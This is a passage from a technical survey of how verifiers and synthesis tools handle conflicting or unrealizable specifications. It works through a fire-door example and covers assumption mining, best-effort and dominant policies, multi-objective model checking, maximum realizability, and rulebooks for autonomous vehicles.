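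For Maoz and Shalom's lift, "No idle climbing" is a correction set by itself, and "Visit 2" and "Visit 3" together form another. If "No idle climbing" stays and the engineer drops only one of the two visits, the remaining cores also require dropping "Start" and "Visit 1". If "Visit 3" stays, the last core additionally requires dropping "One floor at a time" or "Answer 1". This gives five correction sets:

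| Drop | Requirements left | A policy that meets them |
|---|---|---|
| No idle climbing | 8 | Travel up and down forever |
| Visit 2, Visit 3 | 7 | Answer requests, and otherwise return to floor 1 |
| Start, Visit 1, Visit 3 | 6 | Wait on floor 2, and return there after each request |
| Start, One floor at a time, Visit 1, Visit 2 | 5 | Wait on floor 3, and jump straight back there after each request |
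| Start, Answer 1, Visit 1, Visit 2 | 5 | Wait on floor 3, and ignore requests from floor 1 |

In each case, the verifier certifies that the remaining requirements hold on every trace that meets the assumptions, but it gives no guarantee about the dropped ones.

Proving that each requirement is achievable doesn't prove that one controller can meet them all. A door that is always unlocked meets $R_1$, and a door that is always locked meets $R_2$, so each rule is achievable, but no single door meets both. The two proofs concern different policies, and a controller that switches between them follows a third policy, which neither proof covers. Proofs about the same policy do combine, so a controller that is proved to meet $R_1$ on every trace and $R_2$ on every trace meets both.

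For timing requirements, a solver can search for the largest consistent subset, a method called MaxSMT. Beringer and Wehrheim (2020), in *Consistency Analysis of AUTOSAR Timing Requirements*, apply it to AUTOSAR, a standard for car software. In their example, turn-signal software preprocesses the switch position and then runs a logic task, which takes at least 10 milliseconds but has to finish within 4 milliseconds of the start of preprocessing. Their tool translates the requirements into 11 inequalities, and the solver keeps 10 by discarding the 4-millisecond limit.

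The conflict involves four inequalities, and removing any one of them makes the remaining ten consistent. One of the four expresses the fact that preprocessing can't end before it starts. Beringer and Wehrheim give every inequality the same weight, so discarding this one would count as an equally good solution, although it would be a much worse choice than the one the solver made. An engineer should therefore mark such facts as fixed before the search.

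The search can also be slow. For one set of 100 synchronisation constraints, checking consistency took 0.56 seconds and finding the largest consistent subset took 339 seconds. More importantly, MaxSMT only ensures that the requirements it keeps can hold together in at least one course of events. It would keep both of the door's rules, because both hold if neither alarm sounds.

### Narrowing a requirement

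Dropping $R_2$ altogether gives up more than the conflict requires, since the rules clash only after a double alarm. The engineer can instead narrow the trigger of one rule or both. The table compares these changes with dropping $R_2$ and with assuming $A_1$, that the alarms never sound together:

| Change | What the verifier certifies | What it still permits |
|---|---|---|
| Drop $R_2$ | The door unlocks after every fire alarm | The door never locks |
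| Narrow the trigger of $R_2$ to $l \wedge \neg f$ | The door unlocks after every fire alarm, and locks after every intruder alarm that sounds alone | A burglar can unlock the door by setting off the fire alarm |
| Narrow the triggers to $f \wedge \neg l$ and $l \wedge \neg f$ | The door responds correctly to every alarm that sounds alone | The door locks people in after a double alarm |
| Assume $A_1$ | Both rules hold on every trace without a double alarm | The controller ignores every alarm after the first double alarm |

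The second guarantee implies the third, and the third implies the fourth. Narrowing only the trigger of $R_2$ gives the fire alarm priority, while narrowing both triggers leaves the response unspecified when both alarms are active.

In *Repairing Real-Time Requirements*, Noguchi, Sankur and colleagues (2022) describe a program that automates such changes for requirements with time limits. The engineer marks which conditions or time limits the program may alter. An SMT solver proposes new values, and the program checks that the result has no dead ends and that every trigger can still occur. If a check fails, the program adds a constraint that excludes the fault and tries again. Without the trigger check, a repair could remove a conflict by making one of the rules impossible to trigger.

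One of their examples is a blinking light that must switch on after a period of darkness, but must stay off for 50 time units when the battery is low. They resolve the conflict with a fourth rule, which turns off the blinking mode for those 50 units. This works if the controller sets the blinking mode. If a user sets it, the fourth rule is an assumption about the user. The battery could then also run low during the 10 time units for which another rule keeps the light on, and the fourth rule doesn't resolve that conflict.

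### Finding the missing assumption

No controller can satisfy both requirements during a double alarm, so $A_1$ is the weakest assumption about the alarms that makes $R_1 \wedge R_2$ realizable. Stronger assumptions, such as that the fire alarm never sounds, also work, but the proof then covers fewer situations. A contradictory assumption makes every specification vacuously realizable, so a program that searches for assumptions has to exclude contradictory ones.

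*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis*, by Chatterjee, Henzinger and Jobstmann, does this by requiring that the environment be able to meet the assumption whatever the system does. Their algorithm works on the graph of the game between system and environment:

1. It removes a minimal set of the environment's moves, which gives a safety assumption. For the door, these are the moves that sound both alarms, so the result is $A_1$.
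2. If the system still can't win, it adds fairness conditions to some of the remaining moves. If the environment has the chance to make such a move infinitely often, it must make it infinitely often.

Finding the smallest set of fair moves is NP-hard, so the algorithm settles for a set from which it can't remove any single move.

There may be no unique weakest assumption about the environment that makes a specification realizable. In one hardware example, every request must eventually get a grant, but a cancel signal forbids a grant at the next step. Assuming that no cancel signal ever arrives makes this realizable, but the resulting system can ignore the signal. Assuming that the cancel signal is off infinitely often is better, but it restricts the environment even when nobody has made a request. The assumption $\mathsf{G}(\mathit{req} \to \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{F}\,\neg \mathit{cancel})$ restricts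 the environment only after a request, and it is sufficient. Without the $\mathsf{X}$, it is too weak for a system that must set its output before it sees the input. Infinitely many sufficient assumptions lie between the formulas with and without the $\mathsf{X}$.

Li, Dworkin and Seshia (2011) and Alur, Moarref and Topcu (2013) developed methods that start from a counterstrategy instead. The program looks for a simple condition that the counterstrategy violates, adds it as an assumption, and checks realizability again. If the specification is still unrealizable, it repeats the process with a new counterstrategy. *Synthesizing Approximate Implementations for Unrealizable Specifications* (2020) describes a version that takes candidate assumptions from a library of templates and uses scenarios from the user to choose good ones.

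For the door, any one of three simple assumptions excludes the counterstrategy: no fire alarms, no intruder alarms, or no double alarms. A scenario with only a fire alarm rules out the first assumption, and a scenario with only an intruder alarm rules out the second, which leaves the third, $A_1$.

Somebody still has to judge whether the assumption is true, so *Dynamics-Based Reactive Synthesis and Automated Revisions for High-Level Robot Control* (DeCastro, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) explains each suggestion in plain language. In one example, a robot has to avoid a door whenever the door is closed, but can't stop instantly, so the suggested assumption is that the door doesn't close while the robot is within a metre of it. A user can understand this and decide whether to rely on it, perhaps after fitting a sensor that holds the door open.

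*Optimal Assumptions for Synthesis* (2016) computes the weakest assumptions of two useful kinds. The controller can't make "ensurable" assumptions false, and "input" assumptions don't depend on the controller's outputs. For the original door, $A_1$ is both ensurable and an input assumption. The assumption that someone keeps testing the intruder alarm is not ensurable if the controller can mute the sensor.

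### When an assumption fails

A proof of $A_1 \to (R_1 \wedge R_2)$ shows that the controller obeys both rules at every step before the first double alarm, even on traces where one occurs. If the controller broke a rule earlier, both alarms could still stay silent from then on, because the controller can't affect them. That trace would meet $A_1$ and break a rule, which the proof excludes. At the step of the double alarm itself, the controller may break a rule if it sees the alarms before it sets the door.

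After the first double alarm, the proof no longer guarantees anything. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* gives an example with the same structure, in which a system must grant two kinds of request but never both at once. If the specification assumes that the two requests never coincide, and they do so even once, the system may ignore all later requests. A synthesis tool may use this freedom to make the circuit smaller. A better system would refuse one of the two requests and then continue as normal. Narrowing both of the door's triggers requires this kind of recovery, because each rule applies again as soon as its alarm sounds alone.

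A system that relies on $A_1$ therefore needs a run-time monitor, a program that checks the assumption while the system operates. The monitor raises a flag when both alarms sound. The controller must then break a rule at the next step, so the flag comes too late to prevent a violation. The monitor can still summon a guard, switch to a fallback controller, and alert the operators that the original proof no longer applies.

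A monitor can't detect some failures. If the assumption is that someone tests the alarm infinitely often, no finite record can show that this assumption has failed, because the next test may still come. An engineer can instead assume a deadline, such as a test every 30 days. This assumption is stronger, but a monitor can check it. A monitor that reads only $f$ and $l$ also can't detect a fire that the sensor misses.

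*How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* describes $k$-resilient controllers, which meet their requirements as long as at most $k$ violations of the safety assumptions occur between sufficiently long periods without violations. Such a controller can exist only if the original assumption was stronger than necessary. Since $A_1$ is the weakest assumption for the door, the door doesn't have even a 1-resilient controller.

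A verifier can also certify a system from some states but not from others. For example, a lift with only the requirements "Start", "No idle climbing" and "Visit 2" can't guarantee success from its initial state, which is floor 1 with no request on. From every other state, it can go to floor 2 and stay there. A policy that waits on floor 1 and leaves at the first request therefore meets all three requirements if anyone ever presses a button. The verifier can certify this policy from the first request onwards, though not unconditionally from the start.

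### Best-effort policies

The methods so far change the specification. Best-effort synthesis leaves it alone and compares policies. Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin (2021), in *Best-Effort Synthesis*, give the following definitions for a goal $\varphi$ and an assumption $E$, where an environment is a complete plan for choosing inputs in response to the system:

- Policy $\sigma_1$ *dominates* $\sigma_2$ if it achieves $\varphi$ in every environment that guarantees $E$ and in which $\sigma_2$ achieves $\varphi$.
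- It *strictly* dominates $\sigma_2$ if, in addition, $\sigma_2$ does not dominate $\sigma_1$.
- A policy is *best-effort* if no other policy strictly dominates it.

A best-effort policy always exists, even when the goal is unrealizable. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) sketches a proof for goals on finite traces. A history, meaning the course of events so far, is "winning" if some policy can guarantee the goal from there, "losing" if no continuation achieves it, and "pending" otherwise. The proof starts with any policy and, at a history where it does worse than the best possible value, replaces it from then on with a policy that attains that value. Repeating this for every such history gives a sequence of policies whose limit is best-effort.

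If some policy can guarantee the goal, the best-effort policies are exactly those that guarantee it. Finding a best-effort policy is no harder, in the worst case, than ordinary synthesis from LTL. The algorithm of Aminof and colleagues combines two policies. It uses a winning policy where the system can force a win, and elsewhere a policy that succeeds if the environment cooperates.

For the door without any assumption, every history that respects the rules is pending until both alarms sound together. Before then, breaking a rule would turn a pending history into a losing one, so a best-effort controller must obey both rules. Once both alarms have sounded together, every continuation breaks a rule, so the history is losing for every policy. Anything the controller does then counts as best effort, including locking the door permanently and ignoring every later fire.

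A controller is best-effort for the door's two rules exactly when it satisfies $A_1 \to (R_1 \wedge R_2)$. The verifier can certify that no controller could have done better at meeting *all* the requirements for the whole run. This guarantees little about what happens after the requirements have become impossible to meet.

For other inconsistent specifications, the best-effort label is even less informative. If the door must always be unlocked and must also be locked infinitely often, no policy ever succeeds, so none strictly dominates another and all are best-effort. Every policy is also best-effort if the door must be unlocked exactly when the fire alarm will sound at the next step, because any guess could turn out to be right.

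The assumption also has to be separate from the goal. In ordinary synthesis, an engineer can combine the two and look for a policy that guarantees $E \to \varphi$. Aminof and colleagues show that this can fail badly for best effort. In their example, a robot loads boxes at a port where the managers dismantle any robot that stops while boxes are waiting. The robot's goal is to survive until its rescue. If the assumption is part of the goal, the comparison includes environments that break the managers' rule, for example by sparing an idle robot and dismantling one that works. Doing nothing can then count as a best-effort policy, even though the robot is certain to be destroyed in every environment that follows the rule.

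Later work extends the definition to other settings. *Synthesizing Best-effort Strategies under Multiple Environment Specifications* (Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2021) allows several assumptions about the environment, which may contradict each other. It treats them as separate descriptions instead of joining them with "and", so a contradiction between them doesn't make every policy pass. *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* (2026) applies best effort to several agents, where an agent's policy counts as best-effort relative to the others' policies.

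### Dominant policies

A stronger demand is that a policy should do at least as well as *every* alternative on the same sequence of inputs. In *Automatic Compositional Synthesis of Distributed Systems* (2014), Damm and Finkbeiner call a policy dominant if it meets the specification on every input sequence where at least one other policy would. A dominant policy can therefore fail only on input sequences where all the others would fail too.

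The sensible controller is dominant for the door's two original rules because it succeeds on every sequence without a double alarm, and no controller succeeds on the others. The sequences on which a dominant policy succeeds form the weakest possible assumption about the inputs, which is $A_1$ here. Damm and Finkbeiner prove that, in general, a dominant policy exists exactly when there is a unique weakest assumption.

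Dominant policies don't always exist, because the best choice may depend on future inputs. Suppose the door also has the third rule $R_3$, that a newly unlocked door stays unlocked for one more step. The controller must set the door at each step before it sees that step's alarms, as in Damm and Finkbeiner's definition. Consider two sequences, neither of which includes a double alarm:

- **Intruder alarm at steps 0 and 2:** The door has to be locked at steps 1 and 3. If it unlocked at step 2, $R_3$ would keep it unlocked at step 3. It must therefore stay locked at step 2.
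- **Intruder alarm at step 0, fire alarm at step 2, intruder alarm at step 3:** The door has to be locked at step 1, unlocked at step 3 and locked at step 4. If it first unlocked at step 3, $R_3$ would keep it unlocked at step 4. It must therefore unlock at step 2.

The two sequences are identical at steps 0 and 1, so the controller can't determine which choice is right. Each choice succeeds on a sequence where the other fails. There is no dominant policy and no unique weakest assumption, although best-effort policies still exist.

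If the controller receives each step's alarms before acting, this problem disappears. It can unlock the door immediately when the fire alarm sounds at step 2. Rules that have no dominant policy for one controller may therefore have a dominant policy for another that receives information slightly earlier.

More detail in the world model can help in the same way. In *Does It Pay to Extend the Perimeter of a World Model?*, Damm and Finkbeiner (2011) describe a driver-assistance system that should keep the car safe and, as a secondary aim, avoid unnecessary braking. Their first model doesn't include lanes. When an obstacle appears, braking may be necessary, or it may be pointless because the obstacle is in the other lane, so neither braking nor not braking is dominant. Their second model includes lanes, and a warning occurs only if the obstacle is in the car's own lane. Braking exactly when there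 is a warning is then dominant, though it doesn't guarantee safety, since a damaged tyre can cause a crash whatever the system does.

Dominance is also useful for building several controllers separately. If all the requirements are safety requirements, dominant policies for the individual controllers remain dominant when they run together. This can fail when something must eventually happen, because each controller may wait for another to act first. *Synthesizing Dominant Strategies for Liveness* (2022) addresses this problem.

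Best effort and dominance both treat the specification as a single goal, so neither distinguishes between breaking one rule and breaking ten. Recent work on LTLf, a version of LTL for finite traces, separates the goals. *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) extends best effort to goals in several tiers. If the environment's behaviour makes a further goal enforceable, a best-effort policy enforces it. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (2026) is about finding policies that achieve as much as possible of a list of objectives. One version maximises what the policy can guarantee. Another also takes advantage of what the environment has done so far, and is always at least as good.

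Treating $R_1$ and $R_2$ as separate objectives would improve the door's behaviour after a double alarm, because obeying one of them would still count. But each rule must always hold, so a single violation makes it false for the rest of the run. A controller that locks the door after the first double alarm has already violated $R_1$, and unlocking the door in a later fire does not change that. For the later unlocking to count, the specification has to distinguish one violation from many.

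## How can unavoidable violations be ranked and bounded?

A fire door that locks people in once in ten years breaks $R_1$, and so does one that locks them in every night. To distinguish them, a verifier can bound the probability or frequency of violations, and the people responsible for the building can decide which violations are worse. The bound can't be stricter than what the best possible policy could achieve.

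### The best attainable score

Take the score $\psi(\pi, m)$ from the framework of Dalrymple and colleagues. The best attainable value for a world model $m$ is the least upper bound of this score over all policies:

$$\psi^*(m) = \sup_{\pi \in \Pi} \psi(\pi, m).$$

If every number in the permissible set is greater than $\psi^*(m)$, no guaranteed-safe system exists for that world model, and a sound verifier will reject every candidate. Further training can't help, so somebody has to change the specification, the permissible set, or the part of the world that the model describes.

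Trying out policies gives only lower bounds on $\psi^*(m)$. An upper bound needs a proof that covers every policy at once.

A threshold exactly equal to $\psi^*(m)$ can also be impossible to achieve. Suppose a door must eventually lock for good, and the chance that someone is still inside after $k$ minutes is $2^{-k}$. Locking at minute $k$ scores $1 - 2^{-k}$, so later is better, but never locking scores 0. The supremum is therefore 1, and no policy achieves it.

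### Dividing the violations between two rules

Let each step of the door's model be one day, and let both alarms sound together with probability 0.001 a day, independently of other days (an invented figure). The probability of at least one double alarm in a year is

$$1 - 0.999^{365} \approx 0.306.$$

The ceiling on any policy's chance of keeping both rules all year is therefore 0.694.

The owner might prefer a separate limit for each rule. Let $b_1$ and $b_2$ be the probabilities that a policy breaks $R_1$ and $R_2$ during the year. The probability of breaking at least one rule is at most $b_1 + b_2$ (the union bound), so $b_1 + b_2 \geq 0.306$ for every policy. No policy can meet limits of 0.1 each, because they add up to only 0.2.

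The controller can keep the probability of breaking each rule within a limit of 0.16. It tosses a coin at the start of the year to decide which rule has priority. If a double alarm occurs, it breaks only the other rule. The probability of breaking each rule is then 0.153. A biased coin gives any other split, from never breaking $R_1$ to never breaking $R_2$.

The controller has to remember the result of the toss. If it tosses a new coin after every double alarm, a year with several double alarms may break both rules, and the probability for each rule rises to about 0.167, which is over the limit. (The difference disappears if the limits apply to the expected *number* of violations. The expected total is then 0.365 a year for both controllers.)

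Few people would want a fire door to open or stay shut at random, so the owner would more likely choose the end of the range where $b_1 = 0$ and $b_2 = 0.306$, or try to prevent double alarms. If better wiring cut the chance of a double alarm from 0.001 to 0.0006 a day, limits of 0.1 each would be attainable.

### Trade-off curves

The door example is simple enough to solve by hand. For larger problems, *Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska et al., 2008) gives a general method. A Markov decision process is a world model in which each action in each state leads to the next state with known probabilities. A list of probabilities, one per requirement, is achievable if a single policy meets each requirement with at least its listed probability. The trade-off curve, or Pareto curve, consists of the achievable lists in which no policy can raise one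 probability without lowering another.

In their introductory example, a controller has one choice among three actions, and wants to reach two different goals:

| Action | Probability of reaching goal 1 | Probability of reaching goal 2 |
|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | 0.6 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | 0 | 0.8 |
| $a_3$ | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The controller can achieve any weighted average of these pairs by choosing at random among the actions. The curve is therefore two line segments, one from (0.6, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and the other from (0.5, 0.5) to (0, 0.8).

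To find out whether a list of probabilities is achievable in a larger model, Etessami and colleagues use a linear program. It has a variable $y(s,a)$ for the expected number of times that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. If $\alpha(s)$ is the probability of starting in $s$ and $P(s',a',s)$ is the probability that action $a'$ leads from $s'$ to $s$, the variables have to satisfy

$$\sum_{a} y(s,a) - \sum_{s',a'} P(s',a',s)\,y(s',a') = \alpha(s), \qquad y(s,a) \geq 0.$$

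In words, the policy leaves each state as often as it starts there or arrives there. For each goal $F_i$ with required probability $r_i$, the program adds

$$\sum_{s,a} y(s,a)\,P(s,a,F_i) \geq r_i.$$

If the program has a solution, a policy that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with probability $y(s,a)/\sum_{a'} y(s,a')$ meets all the limits. If it has no solution, no policy does, not even one with unlimited memory.

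Requirements in temporal logic must first be translated into goals of this kind, which adds a record of the relevant past to each state. For the door, the record contains the number of days left and which rules the controller has already broken. One goal is to reach the end of the year with $R_1$ intact, and the other is to reach it with $R_2$ intact. The controller also needs this record to keep sacrificing the same rule.

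The method takes time polynomial in the size of the model but doubly exponential in the length of the LTL formulas. Computing the whole curve is harder. Etessami and colleagues construct models with $n$ states and only two goals whose curves have $n^{\Omega(\log n)}$ corners, a number that grows faster than any polynomial in $n$. They can efficiently compute an approximate curve, where every achievable list is at most a factor of $1+\epsilon$ better than some point on it.

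### Proof that no policy meets the limits

A team that can't find a policy needs to know whether to keep looking. In the example with three actions, suppose the target is (0.55, 0.3). With a weight of 5 on the probability for goal 1 and 1 on the probability for goal 2, the weighted sums for the three actions are 3, 0.8 and 3, so no mixture of them gives more than 3. The target needs $5 \times 0.55 + 0.3 = 3.05$, so these two weights are enough to prove that it is impossible.

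Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024), in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes*, turn this idea into a certificate for models with many steps. Besides a weight $z_i \geq 0$ for each goal $G_i$, the certificate contains a number $x(s)$ for each state. For every state $s$ and every action $a$ available there,

$$x(s) \;\geq\; \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,x(s') + \sum_i z_i\,P(s,a,G_i),$$

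where $s'$ ranges over the states in which the run has not yet ended. These inequalities ensure that $x(s)$ is at least as large as the best weighted total that any policy can achieve from $s$. If the starting state has $x(s_0) < \sum_i z_i r_i$, every policy misses at least one limit.

The door has such a certificate with both weights equal to 1. Before the first double alarm, with $k$ days left, set $x = 1 + 0.999^k$. After the controller has broken one rule, set $x = 1$, and after it has broken both, set $x = 0$. To check a day on which nothing has gone wrong yet, note that the model moves on without a double alarm with probability 0.999 and loses a rule with probability 0.001:

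$$0.999\,(1 + 0.999^{k-1}) + 0.001 \times 1 = 1 + 0.999^k.$$

The inequality therefore holds, and breaking a rule needlessly makes the right-hand side smaller. At the start of the year, $x$ is 1.694. If the limit on the probability of violating each rule is 0.1, a controller must keep each rule with probability at least 0.9. No controller can do this for both rules, because the total would be at least 1.8, which exceeds $x$. Limits of 0.16 require a total of at least 1.68, which the certificate doesn't rule out.

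Baier and colleagues note that researchers have found bugs in the tools that compute such probabilities. A certificate reduces the need to trust the tool, because a much simpler program can check the inequalities. Their procedure first looks for a certificate that some policy meets the limits. If there is none, it computes a certificate that no policy does. Linear programming can find either certificate in polynomial time. *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-objective ω-regular Queries in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) adapts another algorithm so that it also returns a certificate with either answer.

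A proof of impossibility also carries over to the less precise world models that Definition B.1 allows. A policy that sees less can't do better than one that sees everything, and the worst case over a set of distributions can't be better than the result for any distribution in the set. A proof that some policy succeeds doesn't necessarily carry over, because the policy may rely on information that the real controller lacks.

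### Training a policy on impossible limits

A training algorithm may give no clear sign that its constraints are impossible to satisfy. One common method attaches a weight to each constraint and raises the weight while the policy breaks that constraint too often. If the policy can't satisfy the constraints, the weights keep rising indefinitely.

For the door with limits of 0.1, an idealised version of this method would keep switching priority between the rules, because it always puts the rule with the larger weight first. If both weights rise at the same rate, the average violation of each rule would settle at 0.153. If the weight for $R_1$ rises three times as fast, the averages would be about 0.13 for $R_1$ and 0.18 for $R_2$. The relative rate of increase, a technical setting, would then determine how much fire safety is given up for security, probably without anyone intending it.

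*Infeasible optimization problems and the hierarchical augmented Lagrangian method in imitation learning* (2026) considers policies that learn from demonstrations under constraints. It warns that the constraints may be more likely to be impossible to satisfy if they are learned too. It also notes that one earlier method, which its developers discussed as a way to cope with incorrect constraints, has no general theory of whether training converges when the constraints conflict.

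Learned policies can also reach dead ends. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) therefore defines a policy's feasible set as the states from which that policy will keep meeting all the constraints. Unlike the winning region, this set depends on the policy. If it is empty for one policy, another may still succeed, so an empty set is weaker evidence than an infeasibility certificate.

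### What an average hides

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that using several safety specifications, or a probability distribution over them, may be desirable because writing a single adequate one is hard. The simplest way to combine the specifications is to average their scores.

If we average the probabilities of keeping the door's two rules, a controller that always puts fire safety first and one that always puts security first both score 0.847, even though the security-first controller breaks the fire rule in 31% of years.

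The problem gets worse with more specifications. If a policy satisfies 99 of 100 equally weighted specifications perfectly but fails the fire rule every time, its average score is still 0.99. In general, if the weighted average is at least $1-\delta$, a specification with weight $w$ is only guaranteed to score at least $1 - \delta/w$. With 100 equal weights, an average of 0.99 therefore guarantees nothing about any single specification. Guaranteeing 0.99 for each would require an average of 0.9999.

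A weighted average makes more sense if only one of the specifications is correct and each weight is how likely that specification is to be correct. The average is then the probability of meeting the correct specification. But the fire officer's and the security manager's rules both apply, so the verifier should report a score for each.

### Counting how often a rule holds

An average over rules treats each rule as kept or broken. Maximum realizability also takes account of how often the system breaks it. Dimitrova, Ghasemi and Topcu (2018), in *Maximum Realizability for Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, divide a specification into a hard part, which the system must satisfy, and soft requirements of the form $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$, which it should satisfy as far as possible. Each soft requirement has four levels of satisfaction. Their solver converts these levels into points, which depend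 on the number $n$ of soft requirements:

| What the system guarantees on every trace | Formula | Points |
|---|---|---|
| $\varphi$ always holds | $\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ | $1 + n + n^2$ |
| $\varphi$ fails only finitely often | $\mathsf{F}\,\mathsf{G}\,\varphi$ | $n + n^2$ |
| $\varphi$ holds infinitely often, but may also fail infinitely often | $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\varphi$ | $n^2$ |
| None of these | – | 0 |

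The points make it more important to satisfy every requirement to some extent than to satisfy a few completely. Dimitrova and colleagues illustrate this with a museum robot that must repeatedly lead visitors through two exhibitions. The robot should preferably stay out of the staff office, the library, and a narrow passage when it is occupied. However, the key to the second exhibition is in the office, and the only routes between the exhibitions go through the library or the passage.

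With three soft requirements, the maximum score is 39. No controller with six or fewer states could complete the tour. The best eight-state controller scored 25. It enters the office once (12 points), never enters the library (13) and always uses the passage, even when it is occupied (0). With ten states, the solver found a controller that alternates between the library and the passage and scores 30 (12, 9 and 9). The eight-state search took 48 minutes. The ten-state search reached its two-hour limit, but Dimitrova and colleagues state that the controller it found is optimal.

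This scoring gives an unwelcome result for the door. A controller that always puts the fire alarm first scores 7 points for $R_1$ and, in the worst case of a double alarm at every step, 0 for $R_2$. A controller that alternately unlocks and locks the door after double alarms scores 4 for each rule, a total of 8. The alternating controller therefore ranks higher, even though it locks people in after every second double alarm.

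Dimitrova and colleagues also describe the opposite order, which first maximises the number of requirements that always hold. It would favour the eight-state robot and the consistent door, but it would rank a door that always puts the *intruder* alarm first just as high. They write that the right order usually depends on the application. For the door, the engineer should make $R_1$ a hard requirement.

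A later, extended version of this work, *Reactive Synthesis with Maximum Realizability of Linear Temporal Logic Specifications*, lets the user list weaker versions of each soft requirement in order of strength. If $R_1$ is hard and the first weaker version of $R_2$ applies only to intruder alarms that sound alone, the best controller meets that version in full.

A controller with a high total can again leave many requirements unguaranteed. Dimitrova and colleagues also tested the method on power networks, where critical loads must always have power and others should have it when possible. For a network with four supplies, eight loads and 23 soft requirements, the best controller with four states scored 12,503 out of 12,719, or 98%. Given the points in the table, this score is possible only if the controller guarantees 14 of the requirements at every step and may break each of the other nine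 infinitely often.

### Ranking the rules

An engineer can rank rules instead of trading them off against each other. *Minimum-violation LTL Planning with Conflicting Specifications* (2013) studies how to find a plan that satisfies the most important parts of a mission when no plan can satisfy all of it. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes a common way to write such a ranking, which gives each rule a priority level and a weight. A minimum-violation planner tries to break requirements as little as possible, rather than dropping them completely as a correction set does.

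Another 2013 paper, *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning*, reports a test on an autonomous golf cart. The cart overtook a stalled vehicle and then returned to its own lane, even though the road curved to the right. Without the road-safety rules, the optimal route would have cut through the oncoming lane.

Strict priority can favor a large violation of a low-priority rule over a small violation of a higher one. In one scenario in *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), a car could not follow all its rules. The planner relaxed the lowest-priority rule, a minimum speed, and found a route that broke only that rule, with a violation score of 0.646. The paper compares this with a route that scored only 0.111 on the speed rule but also broke the higher-priority lane-keeping rule, with a score of 0.124. Under strict priority the first route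 is better, because no reduction in the violation of a lower rule can compensate for any violation of a higher one.

When outcomes are uncertain, strict priority can make the lower rules irrelevant. Suppose the door's lock jams shut once in a billion uses. A controller that puts $R_1$ strictly first should never lock the door, because each use of the lock slightly raises the probability of trapping someone. A more sensible specification sets a limit for $R_1$, such as one violation in a million years, and requires the controller to do as well as possible on $R_2$ within that limit. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) is an attempt to include risk in such rankings.

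### Rulebooks

That paper builds on the rulebook, a ranking of rules that can be incomplete. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues developed it for self-driving cars at the company nuTonomy, in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (2019). A rule is a function $r$ that gives each outcome a violation score of 0 or more. For a speed limit, the score could be the time the car spends above the limit. For collisions with people, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that a car still brakes when it can't avoid a collision.

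The rulebook orders the rules by importance, and this determines an order on the outcomes. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule $r$ that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a more important rule $r'$ that $x$ violates less:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \forall r\,\big(r(x) > r(y) \;\to\; \exists r' > r : r'(x) < r'(y)\big).$$

Censi and colleagues' rulebooks have "*no* concept of infeasibility", so if every outcome is bad, the car has to choose one of the least bad. *Approximate Multi-Objective Search Under Rulebooks* (2026) notes that a rulebook also can't produce circular preferences, in which $x$ is better than $y$, $y$ better than $z$, and $z$ better than $x$. The door's two rules rank outcomes consistently when placed in a rulebook, even though they contradict each other as requirements.

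The ranking can determine which vehicle a car hits. In one experiment, nuTonomy's planner received false information that two vehicles had appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, and were moving towards the car at 1 metre per second. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 metres per second squared, so it needed about 12.9 metres to stop. With a single rule against collisions, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake. When collisions caused by the car were ranked as worse than collisions caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit the vehicle that was driving the wrong way.

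### A smaller specification for emergencies

Dalrymple and colleagues propose a rulebook as the safety specification for autonomous vehicles. They add a more restricted specification for a backup system, which takes over when a run-time monitor detects that the assumptions in the world model no longer hold. The backup system has its own world model, with weaker assumptions.

The backup specification must be realizable under those weaker assumptions, or it will fail when the main one does. For the door, $R_1$ alone is suitable because it needs no assumption about double alarms. The pair $R_1$ and $R_2$ would be useless as a backup because the double alarm that triggers the switch also makes it impossible to satisfy them both.

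The switch to the backup controller must also happen early enough. When the two vehicles appeared in nuTonomy's experiment, the car had not yet hit anything, but no backup system could have prevented a collision. A verifier should therefore check that the backup controller can meet its specification from every state in which it might take over.

*Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) describes a similar arrangement, in which a normal planner first tries to follow all the rules. If this is impossible because another driver has broken a rule, the rules are too strict, or an assumption is wrong, a second planner looks for a route with the smallest violations. Since this route breaks rules on purpose, a human operator or an automated verifier should approve it first. Without approval, the car carries out a fail-safe manoeuvre that at least avoids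 a collision.

### Who chooses, and what happens if nobody does

Censi and colleagues argue that national and global regulations, not engineers, should set the priorities that concern safety and liability, after an informed public debate. Manufacturers would decide the rest. At the time, nuTonomy's software had about 15 rules. They estimated that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, in roughly a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to discussion.

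The right order can also depend on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may drive against traffic because making progress ranks above the rules of the road. A regulator may therefore have to approve several rankings and the conditions under which each applies.

If two rules have no ranking, some outcomes have none either. Censi and colleagues describe a car that meets an obstacle and has four possible paths:

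| Path | Blocked | Leaves its lane | Too close to the obstacle | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | Yes | No | Yes | Shortest |
| $b$ | No | No | Yes | Second shortest |
| $c$ | No | Yes | No | Second longest |
| $d$ | No | Yes | No | Longest |

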